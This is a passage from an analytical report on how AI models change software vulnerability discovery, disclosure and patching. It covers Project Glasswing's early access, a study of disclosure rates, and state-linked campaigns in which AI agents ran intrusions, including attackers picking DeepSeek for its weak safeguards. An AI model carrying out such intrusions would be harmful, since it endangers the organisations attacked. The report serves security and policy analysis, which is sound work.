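The assumption that nobody adds flaws is the least realistic for software that is still changing. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that vendors keep adding features and that even a security fix can create a new flaw. If programmers add 200 flaws a year and defenders find each one at a rate of μ = 1, the number of unfixed flaws will stay at about 200. At μ = 4, it will stay at about 50. Faster search can therefore greatly reduce the number of unfixed flaws but not eliminate them. AI models may also raise or lower the number of flaws programmers add, since programmers use the models to write more code as well as to check it.

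A vendor can check new code before releasing it, which an outside attacker usually can't do. Murphy and Stone give the example of a flaw in SQLite, a database program, that Google found with AI and fixed before it reached the public. But some companies don't search at all, and the theory gives no reason to think their customers are safe.

Murphy and Stone add that flaws differ in value, and that some famous attacks needed several at once. Fixing one flaw in a chain might therefore stop an average intruder, so partial progress can be more useful than the number of fixes would indicate. But an intelligence service may still need only a few excellent flaws after a vendor has fixed hundreds of ordinary ones.

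Researchers could estimate how close a program is to running out of undiscovered flaws by having two unrelated models search the same version and comparing what they find. If each model finds 300 flaws and 30 are the same, the program has roughly 300 × 300 / 30 = 3,000 flaws, and most remain unknown. If 200 are the same, it has about 450, and the two models have already found 400 of them. The estimate will be too low if both models miss the same kinds of flaw, so it would help to include human researchers in the search. Vendors in Project Glasswing could run this test on their own code without publishing the flaws.

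### Whether a self-interested state would report

The figures so far cover the risk of keeping a flaw, but a state's decision also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) studied the stockpiling of flaws as a game between the United States and an adversary. The United States had just put its new Cyber Command under the director of the NSA, so one person oversaw both defending networks and breaking into foreign ones.

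A simplified game of this kind, with invented payoffs, shows why the choice is difficult. Let G be what a state gains by using a secret flaw, L what it loses if a rival uses the same flaw against it, and p the chance that the rival also finds the flaw. If the state reports the flaw, it neither gains nor loses anything.

| | Rival reports what it finds | Rival keeps what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the flaw | (1 − p)G | G − pL |
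| State reports the flaw | 0 | 0 |

If a state's rival reports every flaw it finds, the state always does better by keeping its own, because the worst that can happen is that the rival gets them patched. The two states will therefore never both settle on reporting. If the rival keeps its flaws, the state does better by keeping its own only if p is less than G/L. In that case both states will keep their flaws, and if an attack harms the victim more than it benefits the attacker, both will on average be worse off than if both had reported.

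As more states acquire capable models, p rises, which strengthens the case for reporting. Suppose that a state loses three times as much from being attacked as it gains from attacking, so that G/L is one third, and that no other state reports the flaws it finds. The state should then start reporting once seven other states are searching if λ = 0.06, or once two are if λ = 0.3. A government acting only in its own narrow interest might therefore disclose more as models spread, even without an agreement.

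This works only if the state has something to lose. A 2017 essay in ;login:, a magazine for systems engineers, takes it as an axiom that countries depend on different software, and suggests that most of the software critical to each country is probably not critical to others. A state has little reason to report a flaw in a program that only its rivals use, since L is close to zero however many others find it. China has been replacing foreign software with its own, which may give other governments less reason to report flaws in the programs it uses. The argument is much weaker for Linux, Chrome or Android, which people use almost everywhere.

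A state can also try to keep a flaw and protect itself, for example by quietly telling its ministries to block the requests that trigger it. That lowers L for the government but leaves most companies and households exposed. It also means telling more people about the flaw, and an observant rival might work out what the new protection is for.

### Secrets that don't last

If ten other states each find a given flaw at a rate of 0.3 a year, a state that already has it can expect to be the only one with it for about four months. The exploits RAND studied stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years. A flaw that an agency wants to save for a war is worth much less if another state might find it within months.

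An agency could respond by using its flaws sooner and against more targets. This is easier than it used to be because models can write exploits quickly. The private group in RAND's study needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, whereas GLM-5.3-Flash built one from known flaws in eight hours. Short-lived flaws can still be useful for espionage, since an intruder can often set up another way to return before anyone patches the first. Defenders might then see more attacks even though each flaw was useful for less time. Using a flaw against more targets also makes it more likely that someone will notice the attack and find the flaw.

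Or the agency could report more flaws, because a lost flaw is cheaper to replace. At OpenAI's figure of $1,270 per Linux flaw, giving one up costs little if the next search finds another that is equally useful. But a rival can replace the flaw just as cheaply, so reporting it may achieve less. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes earlier research by Katie Moussouris, who helped design several bug bounties. She argued that better search tools for defenders would drain attackers' stockpiles much faster than paying for flaws one at a time, especially in mature software.

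I expect agencies to report the flaws that they and their rivals are likely to find again, and to use the rest quickly. To sort them, an agency could run the best published open-weight model on the same code. If that model finds a flaw within a few attempts, other states can find it too, and the agency has little to gain by keeping it secret. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever a developer published a stronger model.

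## Whether early access helps defenders

Delaying the spread of a cyber-capable model protects defenders only if they use the extra months to find and fix flaws. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview.

### Who got the model

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named twelve partners: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All are based in the United States, and many make software that other companies depend on. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

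Firms controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers did not get access either, although they had found many of the known flaws in the partners' products.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 came close to matching Anthropic's model at writing exploits before then.

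In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

### How Mosk measured the effect

Counting the partners' flaws before and after April would not isolate the effect of the model, because AI tools were improving for everyone. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, therefore compared the growth in disclosed flaws at 13 firms with access (the twelve partners and IBM, which joined in May) with the growth at 267 Chinese firms without it. His data cover 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. The main comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026 and estimates

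log(1 + N) = a + m + β × access

Here N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The term a captures lasting differences between firms, and m captures whatever affected all firms in a given month. Access is 1 for a firm that has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more disclosures grew at firms that got it.

Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, the partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of Chinese firms. For a partner that used to disclose 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which let an attacker do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%.

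The method assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same percentage rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant divergence between the groups in the months before the partners got access, and no effect when he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier. Leaving out any one partner made little difference. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison also made little difference, but those firms had only ten disclosed flaws between them.

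The average hides large differences between firms:

| Flaws disclosed per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Huawei (excluded) | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |

Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are much smaller and have to follow China's disclosure rules. China doesn't seem to have held back more flaws after April, but public data doesn't include flaws that never reached a public database.

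He also compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China and estimated an increase of only about 40%, with weak statistical support. This conflicts less with the main result than it appears to, because the comparison stops in May, before some of the 26 may have gained access. The partners' increase relative to Chinese firms was also modest at that stage, at about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

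Some of the 26 may also have had the model all along. Mosk counts the internet company Cloudflare among them, but Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes how Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Cloudflare had no publicly disclosed flaws in April or May. A company that runs a service can often fix it without telling anyone, so public records miss part of what early users did.

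It is harder to tell how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview, because Chinese firms were also barred from Anthropic's public models, including Opus 4.6, released in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February onwards, the effect he attributed to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. That may be too low, because the partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, but public models probably helped too. This gives some support to the case for wider access, since defenders can benefit from a model that isn't the newest.

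### Why fewer flaws per hundred led to attacks

Mosk finds that attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure before the launch, and that this share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the *number* of exploited flaws did not change significantly relative to the large firms outside China. Both before and after the launch, the partners disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

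Both findings can be true because the partners were disclosing many more flaws. Before the launch they disclosed about 340 a month between them, and attackers exploited 6.5 of those, or 1.9%. If disclosures rise by two thirds, to about 570, and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.1% even though customers face as many exploited flaws as before.

The number of zero-days matters more for security than their share, because it better reflects how many attacks people suffer. The fall in the share still suggests that attackers weren't using most of the additional flaws. Fixing those flaws prevents harm only if attackers would have found them later. The fall also reflects how flaws are found. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because someone notices an attack, whereas a model finds flaws by reading code. Adding many flaws found by models lowers the share of zero-days even if attackers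 behave exactly as before.

The number of exploited flaws may yet fall. Attackers had probably prepared most of their summer 2026 zero-days before April, and the partners' products had only about four zero-days a month, so even a large improvement would be hard to see within half a year. Mosk's 95% confidence interval for the change in exploitation within three months runs from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%, so early access could have prevented many attacks or none.

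The number of the partners' flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws. Cheap models that write exploits should increase that capacity. But his count of exploited flaws includes only those disclosed by the end of May, so almost all the attacks it covers happened before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

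### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Mosk's study is a single-author preprint, but other counts also show a jump in disclosures. Epoch AI (2026) counted the flaws rated high or critical that 21 large software organisations disclosed. It found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Mythos Preview. The count has no comparison group, and Epoch AI notes that more people may simply have been looking for flaws. Oracle, one of the 21, traditionally publishes its fixes in quarterly batches, so a single month's count can include a full quarter of its flaws.

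Disclosing a flaw only helps a vendor's customers if a fix comes with it. Mosk checked whether the partners had become slower to fix flaws, using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and publishes them once a fix is ready. The partners took no longer than before, and a slowdown of more than about 13% is unlikely. Linux distributors also passed on fixes for the partners' flaws as quickly as before, typically within a day.

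These records leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and that backlog may be substantial. In May, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mosk measured about 470 extra disclosures a month across 13 firms. At that pace, publishing 10,000 would take 21 months. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different organisations and a flaw in a private system may never be published.

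Nobody outside the programme can check the figure of 10,000 flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but objected that vendors had patched almost none of them and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. The company has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but it also has a commercial interest in reporting a large total.

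The work on open-source software is easier to check because Anthropic publishes a dashboard and a ledger of findings. Each ledger entry includes a *hash*, a code computed from the details of the flaw. Once those details are public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them.

On 22 May, Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard listed 97 patched flaws out of 1,596 reported to 281 projects, according to a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and projects fixed about three. The share of flaws with a known patch doubled to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

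The true fix rate is probably better than 12%. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be wrong, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The number of reports also fell during the autumn when Anthropic removed duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But 37,966 candidate flaws were waiting at the start of the process, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. They confirmed 94% of those as real, including flaws already reported and ones the maintainers might not bother to fix.

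The candidates may also be less serious than they appear. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) examined the ledger after nearly five months. He works for VulnCheck, a security company that keeps one of the two lists of exploited flaws Mosk used. Of the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patches while the ledger showed 202. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his count.

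The figure of 421 dates from late August, about when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Even if it is right, open-source projects had patched fewer than 2% of the 26,153 candidate flaws Anthropic then had when their head start ended. Garrity also found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had found those flaws, or fixed them by accident, while they were waiting to be reported.

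The gap between Google's results and those of a small open-source project exists because Google pays people to fix its code, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers. Some of those volunteers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By Anthropic's count, corporate customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a public model. Many of these companies were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade outside maintainers to act. A longer delay would therefore help open-source projects only if someone also paid for more people to review reports and write patches.

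### Where outside researchers went

Outside researchers have less reason to search a vendor's products for flaws when the vendor has a better model than they do. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, judging by researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they seem to have changed targets rather than stopped searching.

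The shift was small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw in the partners' products every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had specialised in them, or roughly 500 fewer a year in total. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

The partners still had enough outside help. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, and most of the increase came from people who had not been credited with finding any flaws in 2024. The experienced researchers who moved still spread some of the programme's benefit to companies without access, including a few in China, although the estimate for Chinese products is based on very few people.

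### What happens to states left out

A Windows fix protects ministries in Beijing and Washington alike, if they install it. The same is true of fixes for Linux, Chrome and open-source libraries that Chinese and Russian companies build into their products. States without access to Mythos Preview therefore gained something from Glasswing, and those that use more American software gained more.

Software made in those states did not get the same scrutiny. Disclosed flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month in the six months before the launch to 193 a month in the six months after, so Chinese software didn't obviously become worse. But a product can become less safe without changing if attackers get better at searching it for flaws and its maker doesn't. An American agency with a frontier model could search Huawei's code while Huawei had to rely on weaker Chinese models.

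GLM-5.3 should have narrowed that gap, because any Chinese company can run it. But American developers have since released stronger models, and Anthropic's October programme gives its members Mythos 5.1. If developers continue to give each new model to chosen firms first, the gap will reopen with every release. Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control, although a company imposed it. For a government, buying software from local firms therefore has another disadvantage, because those firms may be the last to learn what is wrong with their software.

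States can miss out on early access even if Anthropic does not exclude them. For most new partners, Anthropic's test is whether an attack could affect more than 100 million people, which favours companies that sell worldwide. The payroll system of a country with six million people would fail this test even if everyone there depended on it. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, about a thousand times as many as it had given access by then. Access for members outside the United States also depended on American policy, as the shutdown of Anthropic's newer models that month showed.

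Excluding foreign vendors from early access can also hurt the countries that have it. Many of the exploited flaws in Mosk's Chinese sample were in cheap routers and cameras from companies such as Tenda and TOTOLINK. Attackers take over large numbers of these devices and use them as a network. For flaws in this sample, the first public evidence of exploitation typically came 175 days after disclosure, compared with the same day for the partners' products, so a router's owner may not learn for months that attackers are using the flaw.

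A government could deal with some of this without giving the makers a frontier model, by paying a Glasswing member to search the routers' software and report any flaws to the makers. China's reporting rule might then give Chinese intelligence a few weeks to use a flaw before a patch was ready. That may be acceptable for a router that criminals around the world already exploit.

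## Which defenders fall behind, and why

The vendors with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed far more flaws after April 2026, which left their customers with more patches to install. Most organisations run software that other people wrote, often with a small technical staff or none.

Defenders face at least four problems that are often lumped together as the attacker's advantage. AI makes some of them worse and eases others.

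### Four disadvantages

A defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. If a ministry runs the same program on 20 servers, and each has a 5% chance of having missed the latest patch, there is a 64% chance that at least one is unpatched. Murphy and Stone describe such a case at the American credit agency Equifax, which learned in March 2017 of a serious flaw in software it used. It patched most of its systems within days but overlooked one old web application. Attackers, whom Murphy and Stone identify as Chinese state actors, got in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans.

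AI makes it easier for attackers to probe every system a defender runs. It can also help the defender keep track of those systems, and Murphy and Stone think an automatic inventory would probably have revealed Equifax's forgotten server. Once an attacker is inside, the odds can shift in the defender's favour. An intruder who takes 32 steps, each with a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, has an 81% chance of setting off at least one. An alarm helps only if someone is watching and can react in time.

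A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and here AI mostly helps the attacker. While building a benchmark, a researcher wrote working exploits for several serious flaws within hours, using only Claude Sonnet 3.5, the flaws' public descriptions and the software's change history. A patch can also point to similar flaws nearby. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its file-sharing software SharePoint, and days later Chinese state hackers began using a related flaw that Microsoft had not fixed. Writing patches faster doesn't solve this problem, because it begins when the vendor publishes the patch.

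Old and industrial systems are hard to update. The fix for Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, was simple, but many industrial control systems included OpenSSL, and their makers had to rebuild and test their own software before customers could update. That took weeks, and it never happened where the maker had gone out of business. Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025 that AI was much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Newer models have probably narrowed that difference, but an operator still has to test the result and find a time to stop the machine.

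Finally, the people who suffer from an attack often have no say over the software. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which investigators attributed to North Korea, caused more than $4 billion in losses and brought in about $250,000 in ransom. Equifax paid at least $380 million in compensation, or about $2.57 for each person whose records it lost. This problem predates AI, but if AI leads to more attacks, it will increase the harm that companies don't pay for.

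### How much time defenders have

Published figures on how fast attackers move are hard to compare because researchers measure from different starting points. Google's researchers count from the release of the patch, so an attack that comes earlier has a negative time. The average time fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, gives an average of −7 days for 2025.

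Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures the time until CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, adds a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, starts counting when someone publishes a *proof of concept*, code that demonstrates the exploit.

The main source on defenders is Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly study that this time covers more than 31,000 security incidents. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) dates the incidents to between November 2024 and October 2025. Some of the patching data come from the security company Qualys, which contributed more than a billion anonymised records of how organisations dealt with flaws in CISA's catalogue, according to Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). SecurityWeek reports the results.

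| Source | What it measures | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Mean time from patch to exploitation | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Median time until CISA lists a flaw | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Rapid7 | Mean time until CISA lists a flaw | 61 days | 28.5 days |
| CrowdStrike | Share of exploitation within 48 hours of a public proof of concept | | 88% (January to June 2026) |
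| Verizon | Median time to patch a listed flaw fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) |
| Verizon | Share of listed flaws that organisations patched | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) |

Patching can still prevent some attacks when the mean is −7 days. If attackers used half of the flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the mean would be −7, and a defender who patched quickly could still block every attack on the second half. The figures also leave out flaws that nobody attacks, which are the great majority. According to Rapid7, attackers exploited 0.8% of disclosed flaws in 2025. Defenders can't easily tell in advance which flaws will be attacked.

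If organisations patched only 26% of the flaws, Verizon's median of 43 days can't cover all of them, because fewer than half were ever patched. It presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished patching. If so, the typical delay across all flaws is longer than 43 days. Organisations that use a company like Qualys to track their flaws are also probably better at patching than most.

SecurityWeek also reports that the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch than the year before. An organisation that had patched 38 of 100 flaws the year before now patched about 39 of 150. This comparison of medians is rough, but it suggests that organisations worked about as fast as before and fell behind because they had more flaws to patch. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reaches a similar conclusion and notes that the open-source project cURL ended its rewards for bug reports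 because of the backlog.

Almost all of this happened before April 2026, so defenders were losing ground before models like Mythos Preview existed. Kutscher does not consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI, and thinks the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

Those models have since multiplied the number of disclosed flaws. Defenders' work need not grow in proportion, because one update can fix hundreds of flaws, and the number that attackers exploit did not clearly rise in the first months. The increase is a much bigger problem for an organisation whose staff review each flaw by hand than for a browser user, who may notice nothing.

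### An attack on day 2

Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every H days. The share still open t days after the patch comes out is

2^(−t/H)

If H is 30 days, 95% of systems are still unpatched if an attack comes on day 2, and 50% if it comes on day 30. The table compares these figures with those for owners who patch faster or slower.

| Time to patch half of what remains | Open on day 2 | Open on day 7 | Open on day 30 |
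|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 82% | 50% | 5% |
| 30 days | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| 180 days | 99% | 97% | 89% |

If attackers used to arrive on day 30 and now arrive on day 2, exposure rises from 5% to 82% for the fastest owners and from 89% to 99% for the slowest. Faster exploits therefore do the most harm to organisations that were fairly diligent. The slowest owners were already exposed, so the number of attackers who target them matters more. They also stay exposed for much longer, and 71% of their systems are still open on day 90.

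An owner who wants only 5% of systems still unpatched by day 2 would have to patch half of the remaining ones every 11 hours. This fits the NCSC's advice, after the Zero Energy test, to deal with flaws within hours. Few organisations could patch that fast without installing updates automatically.

### Organisations that relied on being overlooked

Murphy and Stone are mainly concerned with the many organisations they call trailing-edge, which have old software, few security staff and slow procedures. They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

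Murphy and Stone argue that such companies could have weak defences without being attacked, because a criminal attacks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose an attempt to break into a small company has a 10% chance of earning $20,000, so the attempt is worth $2,000 on average. If it takes $10,000 of a skilled person's time, the company is safe despite its bad defences. If a model can do the work for $100, the company becomes a target even though its defences haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect such attacks to increase quickly, while better defences take years.

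The argument assumes that skilled labour was the main limit on attacks, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The direct cost of using AI is already tiny. In one intrusion CrowdStrike examined in October, the attackers' planning agents used about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $17 at the advertised prices AISI used for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

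Even when breaking in is cheap, a criminal still has to turn the access into money, and a spy has to find something worth reading. An intelligence service presumably has little interest in a small bakery, but it may want the bakery's router to launch other attacks from, or a local accountant's mailbox because of one client. Small organisations therefore aren't safe from states, but the flood of attacks that Murphy and Stone predict is more likely to come from criminals.

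There is less support so far for their further assumption that AI will make attackers harder to identify, and therefore bolder. CrowdStrike attributed the October campaign to a group it already knew. In another case, researchers at the security company Kaspersky found Chinese comments in the attackers' scripts and a server that mostly restarted during Chinese office hours, although they could not name the group. There may be other attacks that nobody can attribute because nobody has noticed them. But being harder to identify may not make state hackers much bolder, since those who stay in their own country already have little to fear from identification.

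The assumption that trailing-edge organisations will improve slowly seems right for those that run their own servers. Murphy and Stone point out that companies tend to spend more on security after an attack, and that if many do so at once, there won't be enough specialists to hire. But a company that keeps its email and files with a large cloud provider gets many patches automatically, so its defences can improve even if its management never thinks about security.

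### What attackers have done with AI

In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it calls GTG-1002, the first well-documented state campaign of this kind. The attacks, on about thirty organisations, were largely unsuccessful. Woodward and Rogoyski note that independent analysts thought the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The new elements were how the operators combined these tools and how much work the model did at once.

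A year later a similar approach worked on a larger scale. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used DeepSeek and a second commercial model with ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a model tools, splits an intrusion into tasks and records what the model has learned. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom companies and 19 American organisations.

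It is unclear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine victims' networks, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) puts the number at about 140, based on CrowdStrike's statement that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed signs that gave it "moderate confidence" of a break-in. Even nine victims in 11 days is a good result for what may have been a small team of attackers, and 140 would be extraordinary.

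A person still chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. Between those points, the agents worked much faster than people do. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that human intruders used to issue up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the number could exceed 1,500.

The methods were mostly familiar. Against a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a copy of a mail server's directory from 2022. It contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed, and the agent used them to pose as an administrator and read people's mail. The agent then reached the internal network using connection settings from one user's sent messages and a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. At a drug company, the agent used a login token that had no valid signature, together with a flaw in the handling of data files. Meyers thought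 only the speed and scale of the attacks were new.

Other recorded cases look much the same:

- *Schools in Africa and Latin America.* Kaspersky found that attackers broke in by hand through a database server. Then they installed a program controlled by a model, which took three to four days to compromise the administrators' accounts for the whole network.
- *Government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan.* Deepwatch, a security company, describes suspected Chinese state operators who used DeepSeek to reason and Anthropic's coding agent to carry out commands.
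- *Websites with a known flaw.* In Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), a China-aligned group used AI to improve a public exploit for a WordPress plugin so that it could search for vulnerable servers on a large scale.
- *Cloud accounts.* Another China-aligned group using ARTEX sometimes went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in less than three hours, according to Microsoft, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports.

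In publicly recorded attacks, AI mainly does the work of exploiting known weaknesses, old keys and poor configuration. But security companies report only what they notice, and attacks through unknown flaws are harder to notice. The negative average in Google's data shows that zero-days remain important. Kutscher describes espionage groups that use zero-days on routers and remote-access gateways, which often can't run ordinary monitoring software, and sometimes stay for nearly 400 days.

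The attackers also weren't using the best models for writing exploits. TeamT5 had seen no incident involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. It said they preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap and had weak safeguards. If groups like these switch to a model that writes better exploits, such as GLM-5.3, their attacks may use unknown flaws more often. In October, they apparently needed only an old flaw or an old password to get into most of their victims' systems.

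### What helps defenders

AI can write patches as well as exploits. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and fix flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. In the 2025 final, the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or about four-fifths of those they found. Planted flaws may be easier than natural ones, and maintainers may reject a patch that passes the organisers' tests. But these systems predate Mythos Preview, and the results would presumably be better now.

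Murphy and Stone think this changes little for trailing-edge organisations, because a shortage of patches was never the main problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that vendors fixed 96.9% of its findings within its deadline, usually 90 days. The delay that hurts small organisations comes between a patch's release and its installation. Automatic installation shortens this delay, but some owners have good reasons to avoid it. A hospital can't let a scanner restart at a time the manufacturer chooses, and a faulty update may break a program when the only employee who understood it has retired.

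AI attacks can be fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC assessment from March 2026 that current models were noisy, meaning they set off many alarms. Kaspersky still thought in November that AI posed no fundamentally new challenge for detection, since the commands run on the victim's computer are familiar whoever chose them. ARTEX leaves recognisable names in folders and commands, and National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists several that defenders can search for. Attackers can easily change these names, so searching for them mainly catches careless attackers.

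Speed is the harder problem. Kutscher reports that the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in 2025, and that 52% of organisations discovered the break-in themselves. If an intruder needs three hours, an organisation that takes 14 days will discover the loss too late to prevent it. A defender can respond in minutes only by letting software cut off suspicious machines without human approval. This works for a company with good monitoring and people who can undo the software's mistakes. CrowdStrike, which sells such software, warns that it protects only the machines it runs on, and that the October attackers looked for machines without it.

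*Memory-safe* programming languages could remove a whole class of flaws. In older languages such as C, a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite parts of memory that should be off limits. Memory-safe languages prevent this automatically. In Verizon's data, according to Passwork, 89% of organisations had to patch flaws of this kind in 2025. If models can translate old code into a safer language, as Amodei hopes, the gain would be large and permanent. But it would reach the newest products first, and it would not fix a missing password check or the Greek body's old keys.

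### Where the gap widens

These defences mostly favour organisations that are already well defended. A large vendor can use models to search its code, ship fixes automatically and monitor its network. Its customers share some of the benefit if they use its hosted services or accept its updates, so the gap may even narrow for them.

A company that patches carefully once a month is likely to lose ground for a while, because attackers now arrive before the next round of patches. It can recover by automating updates on its internet-facing systems, which is a limited and affordable task. Small organisations that run their own old servers are in a worse position. Verizon describes attacks on small and medium-sized businesses as opportunistic. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes figures showing that victims' passwords had been stolen in 38% of cases and that devices at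 the edge of their networks were unpatched in 29%. An attacker able to try every business will find more with these weaknesses.

Utilities have a different problem. A water company may know about a flaw but be unable to fix it until the next planned shutdown, or until the controller's maker supplies an update. Its best protection is to keep the controller off the internet and monitor the few connections that remain. We can learn little from the recorded AI campaigns about how well this works, because they mostly involve office networks, email and cloud accounts. AISI's tests showed that a model can attack simulated industrial equipment, but the simulation had no defenders.

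The governments of poorer states are probably the worst placed. A poorly defended small company may be of no interest to a foreign intelligence service, but even a poor country's foreign ministry always has something worth reading. Many of these ministries may have been spared so far because Beijing or Moscow had better uses for its skilled hackers. If a small team with a cheap model can attack 200 organisations in 11 days, it no longer has to choose between them. The targets in October included foreign ministries in Latin America, Asia and the Middle East.

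These governments also have the least money to respond. They compete for security specialists with foreign companies that pay much more, and they often run equipment that its maker no longer supports. Moving email and records to a large cloud provider would probably improve their security more than anything else they could buy, because the provider's staff would patch and monitor the systems. But most of the large providers are American or Chinese, so the move would make these governments more dependent on a foreign power. After the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026, some will hesitate to accept that.

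Some useful measures cost very little. CrowdStrike's advice after the October campaign included changing keys after any suspected leak, including keys in old backups, and updating internet-facing machines. The Greek body could have stopped that part of the attack at any time in the previous four years by replacing its keys. Replacing keys doesn't require an AI model, but someone has to know that the keys exist and have the authority to change them. A ministry with two technicians may have nobody whose job that is.

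## What international agreements can and cannot do

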